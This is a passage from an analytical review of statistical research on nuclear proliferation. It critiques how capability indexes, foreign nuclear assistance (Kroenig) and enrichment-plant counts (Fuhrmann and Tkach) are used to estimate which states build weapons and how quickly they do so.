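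Jo and Gartzke built their index from seven yes-or-no items:

| Item | A country passes if it |
|---|---|
| Uranium | has known deposits or has already produced uranium |
| Metallurgists | produces crude steel or aluminum |
| Chemical engineers | produces nitric or sulfuric acid |
| Nitric acid capacity | produces non-organic nitrogen fertilizer |
| Nuclear engineers | has three years of experience with a reactor |
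| Explosives and electronics specialists | makes or assembles vehicles and makes radios or televisions |
| Electricity | has 200 megawatts of generating capacity, or produces energy equal to 50,000 metric tons of oil |

A country's score is the number of items it passes, from 0 to 7. Jo and Gartzke left out three of Meyer's indicators, including cement production, because almost any country could pass them. They avoided finer measurements because nobody knows how much steel or acid is enough. Their data cover 192 countries up to 2002 and come in two versions. A country that stops producing something loses its point in one version but keeps it in the other, on the assumption that the knowledge survives.

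The scores correlate at 0.987 with Meyer's index and 0.910 with Stoll's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so replacing one index with another should rarely change a statistical finding. But the agreement doesn't show that any of them measures the ability to build a bomb, because all three use much the same indicators.

Singh and Way used simpler measures. One is income per head, and the other is whether a country produces steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, 25 times what Jo and Gartzke require. Most countries with a modest power grid meet Jo and Gartzke's requirement, but reaching 5,000 megawatts takes a fairly large industrial economy. A small country with excellent engineers can fall short because its population doesn't need that much electricity.

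### Singh and Way's estimates

Singh and Way fitted separate models for exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. They included industry, income, military rivalries and disputes, alliances with great powers, democracy and trade. They used a hazard model, in which the chance of acquiring a weapon can rise, fall or stay constant over time, and a logit model, which predicts the probability of each outcome. They concluded that proliferation is strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak integration into the world economy.

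Coles, Brothers and colleagues (2009), in *Utility of Social Modeling for Proliferation Assessment*, collected the estimates for acquisition. The table gives the main ones from the hazard model, with hazard ratios calculated from the coefficients:

| | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity index | 3.19 | 24 | below 0.001 |
| Enduring rivalry with another state | 2.13 | 8.4 | 0.076 |
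| One more military dispute per year | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Defense pact with a great power | −1.01 | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| Income per head, per dollar | 0.0002 | 1.0002 | 0.378 |

The estimate for industrial capacity is by far the largest in the table and the only one that is statistically significant at the conventional level. In any given year, a country with that capacity was about 24 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as a similar country without it.

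The direction of the estimate is more reliable than its exact size. A p-value of 0.001 would imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.6 to about 160. The reported p-value is lower, so the actual interval is somewhat narrower, but it could still include both a moderate advantage and an overwhelming one. Singh and Way's tables also use inconsistent names for the industrial index, so Coles and colleagues had to work out which version the estimate refers to. They took it to be a broader version that includes energy consumption.

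The logit model gives the index a coefficient of 22.59, which would multiply the odds of acquisition by more than six billion. An estimate that large usually means that no country below the threshold acquired a weapon in the data. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficient grows, so the published number depends mostly on where the software stopped. The estimate shows that acquisition below the threshold was rare or absent, but it doesn't measure how much industry helps.

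The results for income are also unsettled. Singh and Way included the square of income per head so that the effect of income could level off or reverse in richer countries. In the hazard model, neither income term is significant, and the estimated chance of acquisition peaks at roughly $4,000 per head. In the logit model, both terms are significant, and the peak is at about $20,000. For a country with an income of $10,000 per head, growing richer therefore lowers the estimated chance of acquiring a bomb in the hazard model but raises it in the logit model.

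### Why a ratio of 24 is not a measure of speed

Singh and Way code acquisition as 0 in every year before a country gets the bomb, 1 in the year it does, and blank afterward. They include countries with no program, so the ratio of 24 reflects which countries had a program as well as which succeeded. For example, if industrial countries were eight times as likely to have a program, those with one would be only three times as likely to succeed in a given year as other countries with one.

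Economic growth can also distort the estimated effect of industrial capacity. Suppose a country starts a program in 1970 with 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Its capacity grows by 7 percent a year, passing 5,000 megawatts in 1978, and its engineers finish a bomb in 1982. Even if the growing power grid made no difference to their work, the data would show eight years of failure below the threshold and a success above it. Because Singh and Way's model cannot measure time from a program's launch, its estimate of industry's effect can include progress that came from years of work.

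Neither problem rules out that industrial capacity speeds up a weapons program. Power shortages could easily delay an enrichment plant, and a country without a chemical industry has to import or build more of what it needs. But Singh and Way's estimate would be much the same if industrial capacity mainly influenced which governments tried to build a bomb.

### Jo and Gartzke separate starting from succeeding

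Jo and Gartzke use one equation for whether a country has a weapons program in a given year and another for whether a country with a program has weapons. Both are probit models, which turn a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability:

P(program) = Φ(β1x1 + β2x2 + …)

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Jo and Gartzke estimate the second equation with a censored probit, which allows for the fact that countries with programs are not a random sample. For example, a determined leader may be more likely both to start a program and to finish it. If researchers cannot measure determination, an ordinary model fitted only to countries with programs could give misleading results.

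The results for capability differ between the two equations. As Coles and colleagues summarize them, security concerns and technological capability help explain which countries have programs, while security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics help explain which of those countries possess weapons. The seven-item index falls under technological capability, so a country that makes acids, cars and fertilizer is more likely to have a program, but the index is not among the main explanations of whether that program succeeds.

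Economic capacity, which does matter at the second stage, measures something else. Jo and Gartzke calculate it as

economic capacity = (share of world energy + share of world iron and steel) / 2

This measures the size of a country's economy relative to the rest of the world, so a large, poor country can score higher than a small, rich one. One plausible explanation for the result is that a large country can pay for several approaches at once and absorb expensive failures, while a small country with the same skills cannot.

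Of all these estimates, the one for possession comes closest to measuring speed, because it compares only countries with programs. But Jo and Gartzke's second equation counts every year in which a country has weapons, not just the year it first gets them. By their dates, Britain took 11 years to build a bomb and South Africa took eight. Yet by 2002 Britain had possessed weapons for 51 of its 62 program-years, or 82 percent, compared with 12 of 20, or 60 percent, for South Africa. Britain looks more successful because it started early and kept its weapons. It also had the larger economy, so the comparison makes economic size look helpful even though the country with the smaller economy built its bomb faster.

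Jo and Gartzke's replication data also record whether each country had weapons in the previous year. Including this variable in a model removes much of this distortion, because the estimate then depends mainly on the years in which a country's status changed. But only nine countries in the data acquired weapons, and five of them were great powers, so it is hard to separate economic size from everything else the great powers had in common, including an early start.

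### Sagan's objection: self-sufficiency is not time

Sagan argues that the indexes at best measure self-sufficiency, not how soon a country could have a bomb. The time needed depends largely on whether the country can produce fissile material. A country can pass all seven of Jo and Gartzke's tests without an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A small reactor earns it the point for nuclear engineers, but that reactor may produce very little plutonium.

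The scores can be badly wrong, as those for 2001 show. North Korea was scored as lacking full capability because it failed the tests for chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. At the time it was a major exporter of long-range missiles and was known to have separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor, and it tested a nuclear weapon five years later. Trinidad and Tobago ranked as more capable because it passed five tests, failing only those for uranium and reactor experience, while North Korea passed four.

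South Africa also fell short, for lack of chemical engineers and nitric acid, although it had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still had at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under international inspection. It ranked below Egypt, which had two research reactors and no bomb.

Some of these errors may come from missing statistics. Jo and Gartzke took most of their production figures from the *UN Statistical Yearbook*, and a secretive government that reports little to the United Nations can fail a test it should pass. Better reporting would correct North Korea's score for acids or radios, but the larger problem would remain, because the score would still not count the plutonium.

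Public debate has also confused ability with time. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, mentioned estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. He was describing what they could do if they had the fissile material. The following year Greenpeace cited him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons "in several months", without the condition that they had the material.

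An estimate of the time needed to build a bomb has to be based on the tasks involved. Robert Harney and colleagues, whose 2006 study Sagan reviews, divided a uranium weapon project into 196 tasks, starting with 120 metric tons of uranium concentrate. They estimated that a country would need 338 weeks to produce six weapons at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash program. Even a country with a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks for its first weapon. Sagan doubts these figures too, because they assume American standards of testing and competence. A less competent team would take longer, while one willing to skip some tests could finish sooner. Still, unlike a score of five out of seven, the estimate is in weeks, and a critic can dispute the time allowed for a particular task.

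### The "diffusion" variable

Jo and Gartzke also wanted to know whether the spread of nuclear knowledge had made proliferation easier. They had no direct measure of knowledge, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938:

diffusion = ln(year − 1938)

The value is 1.95 for every country in 1945 and 4.14 for every country in 2001, whether the country has thousands of nuclear physicists or none. Sagan objects that the variable does not measure knowledge as such. It may pick up some change over time that affects proliferation, but the model cannot identify which one. Superpower rivalry and the number of independent states also changed over those decades.

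Jo and Gartzke drew a policy conclusion from their diffusion result. They argued that the effect of diffusion outweighed the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that enthusiasm for the treaty "appears to be misplaced". One of their measures of the treaty's influence is the share of the world's states that had joined, which, like the diffusion measure, is the same for every country in a given year. Both variables rose after the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so their effects are hard to separate. Thousands of country-years add little here, because each variable has only one value per year. The result is weak evidence that diffusion outweighed the treaty's effect, and it doesn't show that later programs moved faster.

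### Can a crude index still be right on average?

A defender of the indexes could reply that a few absurd rankings do not make them useless. Researchers often use crude measures that are wrong about individual cases but right on average. Trinidad and Tobago is one of 192 countries, and a statistical model can still work despite such errors if high-scoring countries are generally better at building bombs.

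There is good evidence for part of this reply. Jo and Gartzke's index does help predict which countries have programs. Using Singh and Way's data, Coles and colleagues measured how much each characteristic reduces uncertainty about whether a country acquires weapons. They defined uncertainty as

U = −Σ p·log2(p)

where p is the probability of each possible outcome. It is highest when acquisition and non-acquisition are equally likely, and zero when the outcome is certain. The broader industrial index came first, with a value of 0.298. The frequency of disputes scored 0.266 and income per head 0.247, while a great-power alliance scored only 0.001. The method treats the characteristics as independent of one another, which the team acknowledges is untrue. Rich countries tend to be industrial, so the scores for income and industry partly reflect the same information.

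In 2011, Coles and colleagues tested a larger model on past years. It predicted better with technical and social factors together than with either kind alone, so technical capability adds some information beyond rivalries, alliances and forms of government. But the test measured whether the model put countries in the right category, from uninterested to acquiring. A model could do that well without distinguishing a six-year program from a 20-year one.

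The reply is much weaker on speed. If the seven-item index predicted speed on average, it should help explain success among countries that already have programs. Jo and Gartzke's second equation comes closest to testing this, and the index is no longer among the main findings there. An index can predict which governments will try to build a bomb without reliably predicting how quickly they will succeed.

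That result is not conclusive either. Countries with programs tend to have high scores, which leaves little variation from which to estimate an effect. A study of professional basketball players might similarly find that height hardly predicts points scored, even though height strongly affected who became a professional. Industrial capacity could be necessary for a bomb and still seem unimportant among countries that nearly all have enough of it.

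Individual errors also matter more in the smaller group. South Africa is one of 192 countries in the full data but one of only nine that Jo and Gartzke list as having acquired weapons. In the version of the index where countries keep their points, any item marked missing for South Africa in 2001 is also marked missing for 1979, when it built its first bomb.

The data ended in 2002, four years before North Korea tested a bomb. Jo and Gartzke recorded the country as having a program but no weapons, so its low score on the index appeared to confirm that capability matters.

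A weapons program can also increase a country's industrial capability. A government that wants a bomb may build a reactor or start producing uranium for that purpose, and each can add a point to its score. Part of the link between high scores and weapons programs may therefore come from the programs themselves. The score stops at seven, however, so a country that already has seven points would gain none by completing an enrichment plant and producing enough uranium for a bomb.

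## Kroenig: does foreign help speed up a program?

Measures of industrial capacity don't account for foreign help, which several countries received. France built Israel a reprocessing plant, the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design. Kroenig collected cases like these and found that countries with such help were much more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He estimated the chance of getting a bomb in a given year, so calculating how many years foreign help saves requires further assumptions.

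### What counts as help

There are good reasons to expect foreign help to save time. A supplier can hand over a working design, so engineers can copy it instead of inventing their own. It can also send people who have run the same kind of plant before. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Suppliers often provide help cheaply or for free because they have strategic reasons for giving it. Help can also advance a program faster than diplomats can respond. Israel went from a small research reactor to a bomb in less than a decade, and by the time American intelligence agencies understood how far the program had got, Washington had few ways left to stop it.

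Kroenig counts a state as a recipient of sensitive nuclear assistance if a capable supplier state has ever helped it with weapon design, weapon-grade material, or an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with a plant counts even if the supplier provides only key components, such as centrifuges or hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians handle spent fuel. Bombers, missiles, scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and reactors do not count.

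Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive help, so he classifies India as unaided, even though the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor supplied by Canada. He does not count spying either, so the Soviet Union is in the same group, although its agents had obtained the American plutonium bomb design. Britain is also in this group, and its scientists had worked on the wartime American project. At least three of the "unaided" nuclear powers thus had valuable help of some other kind. If that help saved them time, comparing them with Kroenig's recipients understates how much time foreign help can save.

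Kroenig started from a database maintained by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, added published histories, and required at least two sources for every transfer. He argues that few secret transfers are missing, because they usually become public within a few years and his data end in 2000. However, historians and journalists may study successful programs more closely than failed ones, which would make it easier to find two sources for help to Pakistan than for help to a failed program. Missing transfers to failed programs would make help look more effective than it was.

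The search produced twelve recipients. The last column gives the dates in Kroenig's account for those that had a bomb by 2000.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Help with | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | reprocessing | – |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
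| Taiwan | 1975 | France | reprocessing | – |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | reprocessing | – |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | reprocessing, enrichment | – |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | reprocessing | – |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment | – |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | reprocessing | – |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | – |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment | – |

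Six other countries acquired weapons in the same period without sensitive help: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa.

Kroenig's statistical data do not always match his discussion of individual countries. He uses Egypt as an example of a state that failed because it could not find a supplier, after both the Soviet Union and China had turned it down, but the data list it as a recipient from 1980 onward. The statistical models also do not distinguish between a little help and a lot, as his case studies do. He describes Iraq and Taiwan as having received little help, but the data give them the same value as Israel, which got a large reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design from France.

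### Four estimates of the effect

Kroenig fitted four Cox models to estimate how much a characteristic multiplies a country's chance of acquiring a weapon in a given year. The hazard ratios and confidence intervals below are calculated from his coefficients and standard errors.

| Model | Countries | Coefficient for help | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help alone | 156 | 3.323 | 28 | 4.3–179 |
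| Help and eight controls | 156 | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3–28 |
| Help and six controls | 156 | 2.024 | 7.6 | 1.6–35 |
| Help and eight controls, only countries with programs | 18 | 1.478 | 4.4 | 1.1–17 |

The controls include income, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. Adding them cuts the ratio from 28 to 8.1, because recipients tended to be more industrial and to have more enemies than other countries. Kroenig reports the 8.1 as an increase of 711 percent and the 4.4 as one of 338 percent.

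The 4.4 is the closest of these to an estimate of speed, because every country in that model had a weapons program.

Kroenig's estimate for industrial capacity is much larger than his estimate for foreign help. He uses Singh and Way's threshold for steel and electricity. Countries that meet it have a hazard about 31 times as high as similar countries that don't, which he reports as an increase of 2,986 percent. Among countries with programs, the ratio is still about 26. This is better evidence than Singh and Way's own that industry helps programs succeed as well as start. It also differs from Jo and Gartzke's result, perhaps because the threshold of 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity is high enough that only some countries with programs meet it. But economic growth during a program can distort this estimate too.

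Military rivalry multiplies the hazard by about 11 in the full sample, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Among countries with programs, neither rivalry nor an alliance with a nuclear power has a significant effect. Kroenig concludes that scholars should worry less about which states want nuclear weapons and more about which can build them. The sample of countries with programs is a poor test of that conclusion, because every government in it has already shown that it wants a bomb badly enough to start a program.

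All these intervals are probably too narrow. The models with eight controls estimate nine coefficients from at most nine acquisitions, while a common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per coefficient. Some of the standard errors also look too small. In an ordinary Cox model, each acquisition adds at most 1/4 to the statistical information about a yes-or-no variable, so with nine acquisitions

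standard error ≥ 1 / √(9 × 1/4) ≈ 0.67

Kroenig reports standard errors of 0.64 for help in the second model and 0.39 for industrial capacity. They can be this low because he uses robust standard errors, which allow for repeated observations of the same country. Robust standard errors tend to be too small when a few countries determine the result. In the model limited to countries with programs, a standard error only 9 percent larger would widen the confidence interval enough to include a ratio of 1, which means no effect.

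### From yearly chances to years saved

The time saved by a ratio of 4.4 depends on whether the hazard stays constant or, more realistically, rises as the work advances. The table shows what Kroenig's estimate implies for a program that would typically take 15 years without help.

| Hazard ratio | Constant hazard | Hazard rising with the square of time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (low end of the interval) | 13 years | 14 years |
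| 4.4 (estimate) | 3.4 years | 9 years |
| 17 (high end) | 0.9 years | 6 years |

The study is therefore consistent with foreign help saving as little as one year or as much as 14. The central estimate could mean that help saves about six years or nearly 12, depending on how the hazard changes over time. These figures assume that help is available from the start of the program. Pakistan's program began in 1972 and China's transfers began in 1981, so Chinese help could not have shortened the first nine years.

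Among actual programs, foreign help did not obviously save time. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the three successful programs with sensitive help took eight years (China), 11 years (Israel) and 15 years (Pakistan), an average of about 11. The six without it took three years (the United States), six (the Soviet Union), six (France), eight (South Africa), ten (India, up to its 1974 test) and 11 (Britain), an average of about seven. Kroenig's later date for Pakistan's first weapon, 1990, would raise the average for the aided programs further.

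When failed programs are included, the states that received sensitive help still did not succeed more often than the others. Jo and Gartzke list 19 states with programs, not counting wartime Germany and Japan. Eight of the 19 are among Kroenig's recipients, and three of those eight (38 percent) had a bomb by 2000. Of the 11 that received no sensitive help, six (55 percent) had one.

These comparisons don't show that help is useless or slows programs down. The unaided group includes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which could spend far more than Pakistan, and a country that can manage alone has less reason to ask for help. Kroenig uses controls to correct for such differences. But recipients with programs succeeded less often than non-recipients, so the positive estimate must come from the controls and from the timing of help within each program. Nine acquisitions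 provide very little data for these adjustments.

### Suppliers may choose likely winners

France may have helped Israel partly because Israel seemed capable of building a bomb. If suppliers generally prefer capable and determined recipients, those countries would have done well without help, and their success would wrongly appear in the models as an effect of the help.

Kroenig's companion article, *Exporting the Bomb*, provides a partial answer. It finds that the supplier's own strategic situation best explains who gives sensitive help. States are more likely to give it when they are not much more powerful than the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when the supplier is less exposed to pressure from a superpower. None of these conditions concerns the skill of the recipient's engineers, which makes it less likely that suppliers select for competence. But a recipient that shares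 an enemy with its supplier has a reason to work hard on a bomb, so suppliers could still end up helping the more determined states.

Kroenig also tried to make the comparison fairer by matching each country-year with foreign help to a similar one without it. Before matching, 75 percent of the recipients' country-years met the test for industrial capacity, compared with 23 percent of the others. For involvement in an enduring rivalry, the figures were 76 and 27 percent. Matching reduced both gaps to less than three percentage points. The gap in alliances grew from less than half a point to about eight points, though it was still not statistically significant.

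The matched data contain 280 observations from 48 countries. The estimated coefficient is 2.552, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 12.8 (interval 1.7 to 96). Kroenig describes this as an increase of more than 1,200 percent, though the coefficient implies about 1,180 percent. He infers that the unmatched models, if anything, underestimate the effect of help.

That inference does not extend to speed. Kroenig did not match countries on whether they had a weapons program, so the procedure could pair Pakistan with a country of similar wealth, industry and rivalries that was not trying to build a bomb. The 12.8 figure therefore mixes starting a program with finishing one, as the 8.1 figure does. Matching also cannot correct for a leader's determination, which the data do not measure. Kroenig presents the matching only as an additional check and notes that methodologists disagree about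 how to apply it to data that follow countries over time.

### A variable that never switches off

Kroenig counts a country as a recipient from the year it first gets sensitive help, and it remains one permanently. Pakistan became a recipient in 1974, when it received French help with reprocessing. China supplied a weapon design and highly enriched uranium in the 1980s. By Kroenig's dates, Pakistan assembled a weapon 16 years after 1974, but only nine years after Chinese help began in 1981. The model can't be used to determine which supplier made the difference, or whether the French help contributed much at all.

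Coding help this way is defensible. A plant remains after the foreign technicians leave, and trained people keep much of what they learned. Treating minor help the same as major help should also usually lower the estimated effect, because recipients that got little of value bring down the average, so the effect of a complete plant with experienced operators could be larger than Kroenig's models suggest. But researchers cannot use this argument to estimate how much time a particular kind of help would save.

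Critics can also point out that nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000. North Korea tested one in 2006, leaving eight without one. The time from each country's first help to its first bomb, or to 2000 if it had none, adds up to about 185 years, during which three countries acquired a bomb. Even a recipient, then, was unlikely to acquire its first bomb in any given year.

The recipients' low success rate is compatible with a high hazard ratio. Three of the 12 recipients acquired weapons, compared with six of the other 144 countries in Kroenig's data, so recipients had a much higher success rate than other countries. Some recipients were also not trying to build weapons. Neither standard list shows a weapons program for postwar Japan or Algeria. The low success rate is more of a problem for the claim that help speeds up a program, because the recipients' advantage disappears from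 the simple counts once they cover only countries with programs.

### How much depends on three countries

Kroenig ran many checks on the main result. He changed the dates on which countries acquired weapons, dropped control variables one at a time, and tried other kinds of statistical model. He also added sensitive assistance as a variable to Singh and Way's models and to Jo and Gartzke's. The estimated effect of sensitive assistance remained positive and statistically significant throughout.

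The check on dates supports conclusions about the chance of getting a bomb more than conclusions about the time it takes. Changing the date of Pakistan's first weapon from 1990 to 1987 should barely change the hazard ratio, but it shortens the program's estimated length by three years.

In another check, Kroenig found similar results when the outcome was exploring, pursuing or possessing nuclear weapons instead of acquiring them, which gives some reason for doubt. If help worked only by speeding up the engineering, we would have little reason to expect it to predict which countries take an interest in the bomb. The offer of a plant may tempt governments that had not planned a weapon, but it is at least as plausible that governments that already want one look for a supplier. In that case, receiving help is partly a sign of ambition, and the hazard ratio for acquisition includes the effect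 of that ambition.

Kroenig also removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, which did not change the findings. Removing any two of them made the effect of help statistically insignificant. He finds this unsurprising, since it leaves only one country that received help and built a bomb. That is a fair defense of his procedure, but the statistical case still depends on three programs. If China would have tested at about the same time without Soviet help, and Israel would have succeeded without help, the other 153 countries provide little evidence that help makes a difference.

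### Help without experience

A uranium centrifuge is a metal cylinder that spins at around 300 meters per second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to control it. Engineers learn to run these machines largely through practice, and they cannot put everything they learn into a manual. Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. Montgomery, who wrote the 2009 critique of the field with Sagan, argued in 2005 that states without tacit knowledge would struggle to build a bomb even with foreign help.

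In the 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me: When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear Programs", Montgomery made the stronger claim that help can hold a program back. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists it among the critiques of research linking the supply of nuclear technology to proliferation. Help could slow a program if leaders put off their own research while they waited for a delivery, or if engineers committed to a foreign design they did not understand well enough to repair and had to start again when the supplier pulled out.

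Kroenig accepts that tacit knowledge is important but argues that suppliers can pass it on. All three of his successful recipients got expert help as well as equipment. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians, France trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests, and Chinese technicians worked in Pakistan. The two arguments are compatible if foreign help speeds up a program when experienced people come with it, and otherwise has little effect or even does harm.

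Kroenig's models cannot test that idea because they use one variable for both kinds of help. A test would require data on which suppliers sent people, how long they stayed, and how far along the program was when they arrived. Even then, with only 12 recipients and three successes, the comparison would be closer to a set of case studies than a statistical test. The estimate of 4.4 is best understood as an average over very different transfers, some of which may have slowed the recipient down.

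### Civilian help and the decision to start

Most nuclear cooperation is civilian, and Kroenig's definition excludes most of it. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to begin weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. According to Fuhrmann, this holds even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors.

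Kroenig had tested reactors separately and found the opposite relationship. Countries that had ever received foreign help building a reactor were less likely to acquire weapons, and the difference was statistically significant in some models. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for civilian technology. Another possible reason is that the earliest nuclear powers built their own reactors, before there was much of an export market.

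The two studies also measure help differently. Kroenig's reactor variable is yes or no, while Fuhrmann's results concern the number of cooperation agreements. A country with one imported research reactor and a country with dozens of agreements can therefore look the same in Kroenig's study but very different in Fuhrmann's. In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article.

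Fuhrmann's finding about beginning programs is not about speed, and his finding about building bombs may only reflect that more countries tried. The same caution applies to Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 article "Talking Peace, Making Weapons", which examined technical cooperation by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miller places it among the studies that found recipients of help more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. The relevant help in their study is technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

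Miller separates starting from finishing more clearly. He describes three ways in which a nuclear energy program, meaning one that generates electricity or builds reactors to do so, might lead to a bomb:

- It provides means, such as trained scientists and reactors that produce plutonium. This should make a country more likely both to start a weapons program and to complete it.
- It creates motives, for example a nuclear bureaucracy that wants a larger budget. This should affect only the decision to start.
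- It offers political cover, because a country with power reactors has a peaceful reason to buy enrichment technology. This should affect only the chance of completing a weapon.

Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had weapons programs, those with energy programs were not significantly more likely to acquire a bomb. This second finding bears on speed, and it does not support the idea that civilian reactors help countries get the bomb sooner. But so few countries have acquired a bomb that the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence of no difference.

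His explanation is that energy programs add technical skill but also attract opposition. They buy from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies opportunities to infiltrate them. Their reactors and research centers are easy to watch, and inspectors usually visit the main sites. A country with an energy program also has more to lose from sanctions. Its weapons engineers might work faster because of their civilian training but lose that time when foreign governments intervene, so the energy program would have no visible effect on the chance of success.

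After India's 1974 explosion, most major suppliers made their civilian nuclear help conditional on the recipient joining nonproliferation agreements. Using case studies of how governments decided whether to join, Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, concludes that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made any later attempt to build a bomb harder. Gibbons argues that research on civilian help overlooks this effect. If so, civilian help discouraged some states from starting weapons programs. The case studies concern the decision to join, so help may still have sped up the programs that did start.

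### Help as a way to learn about the recipient

Governments that want to stop proliferation still give technical help to countries that might build a bomb. This seems self-defeating, and the evidence that other rewards work is not strong either. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, reviews research suggesting that aid and cooperation agreements are too weak to win meaningful concessions or risk spreading sensitive knowledge. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, offers one explanation for why governments still give technical help. In his formal model, help shortens the time the recipient needs to build a bomb, but it also gives the donor information about the recipient's competence.

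Suppose a donor doesn't know whether a country would need five years to build a bomb or 15. A country that could do it in five has a stronger bargaining position and will want more in return for agreeing not to build one. If the donor offers too little, the country builds the bomb, and if the donor offers too much, it wastes money. By helping with a civilian project, the donor can see how well the local engineers perform and adjust the offer. But the help might also cut the time needed from five years to four, or from 15 to 12, which would strengthen the country's bargaining position in either case. In Spaniel's model, donors sometimes accept this drawback to get the information.

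The donor can also misread this information. If the project goes badly for reasons other than incompetence, the donor may reduce its offer even though the country is as capable as the donor first thought. The country then does better by building a bomb. In this case, help causes proliferation through a bargaining mistake, in addition to any effect on the engineering.

Spaniel assumes that help speeds up the work, so the model is not evidence that help has this effect. It does suggest why the effect might not show up in data on civilian help. When donors correctly identify a competent recipient, they may offer it enough to make it stop pursuing a bomb. The data then include a country that received help and never built a bomb, even though the help had shortened the time it would have needed.

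## Fuhrmann and Tkach: enrichment and reprocessing plants as a measure of latency

Steel output and foreign assistance matter to a bomb program largely because they help a state build plants that produce fissile material. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted these plants directly. Their Nuclear Latency dataset lists every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find worldwide from 1939 to 2012. It covers 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons.

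### One row for each plant

Fuhrmann and Tkach started with the 69 countries that had run a research reactor, since a country without one would be very unlikely to build an enrichment plant. They then searched trade journals and other open records country by country. They included a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it. They ruled a country out only when at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such plants, which removed 38 of the 69. They count 241 plants in their article, but the released data contain 253 (Fuhrmann 2016, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*).

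Each row gives the plant's type, size, and dates of construction and operation. It also records whether the plant had a military use, whether work on it began in secret, whether inspectors had access, and whether a foreign government helped. Separate columns flag doubtful judgments about military use and foreign help. These five plants come from *nl_1.2_df*, a copy of version 1.2 of the data:

| Plant | Type and size | Construction began | Operation began | Secret | Military |
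|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ain Oussera, Algeria | reprocessing, laboratory | 1986 | 1992 | yes | no, but doubtful |
| Ezeiza, Argentina | reprocessing, laboratory | 1968 | 1968 | no | no, but doubtful |
| Ezeiza II, Argentina | reprocessing, pilot | 1978 | never | no | no |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | enrichment, pilot | 1979 | 1987 | yes | yes |
| Lucas Heights, Australia | enrichment, laboratory | 1965 | 1972 | no | no, but doubtful |

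According to the 2015 article, about 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, 30 percent were pilot plants and 30 percent were commercial. About 60 percent had a military use, and 22 of the 31 countries built at least one military plant. Twenty-one countries built at least one in secret. Foreign governments helped with 70 plants. The number in operation peaked in 1987, at 99 plants in 22 countries.

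These data still include judgments about intent. For example, the entry for Pilcaniyeu describes a secret military plant, although Hymans denies that Argentina ever had a weapons project. The number of plants is also a poor measure of output, because a plant enters the data once construction starts, even if it never runs, and Iran's transfer of enrichment work from Tehran to Natanz counts as two plants.

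### Could build a plant, or has built one

The Nuclear Latency dataset records whether a country built an enrichment plant, while older indexes use figures for steel and acid to estimate whether it could eventually build one. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score on Jo and Gartzke's index in 2001, although they had only research reactors, with no nuclear power stations and no means of making fissile material. Counting plants therefore answers Sagan's main objection to the older indexes.

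Measuring latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants creates its own errors, because Fuhrmann and Tkach treat any country with one working plant as able to build nuclear weapons. Their 31 countries include Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, and Iraq and Libya, which both failed to build a bomb. Researchers can exclude laboratories, but no size limit works well for every country. Counting only commercial plants, for example, would leave out Israel and North Korea, which made enough material for weapons without any.

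The dataset also doesn't cover weapon design, explosives or missiles, so two countries with identical plants look equally close to a bomb even if only one has people who can design it.

### Smith and Spaniel's estimate of proficiency

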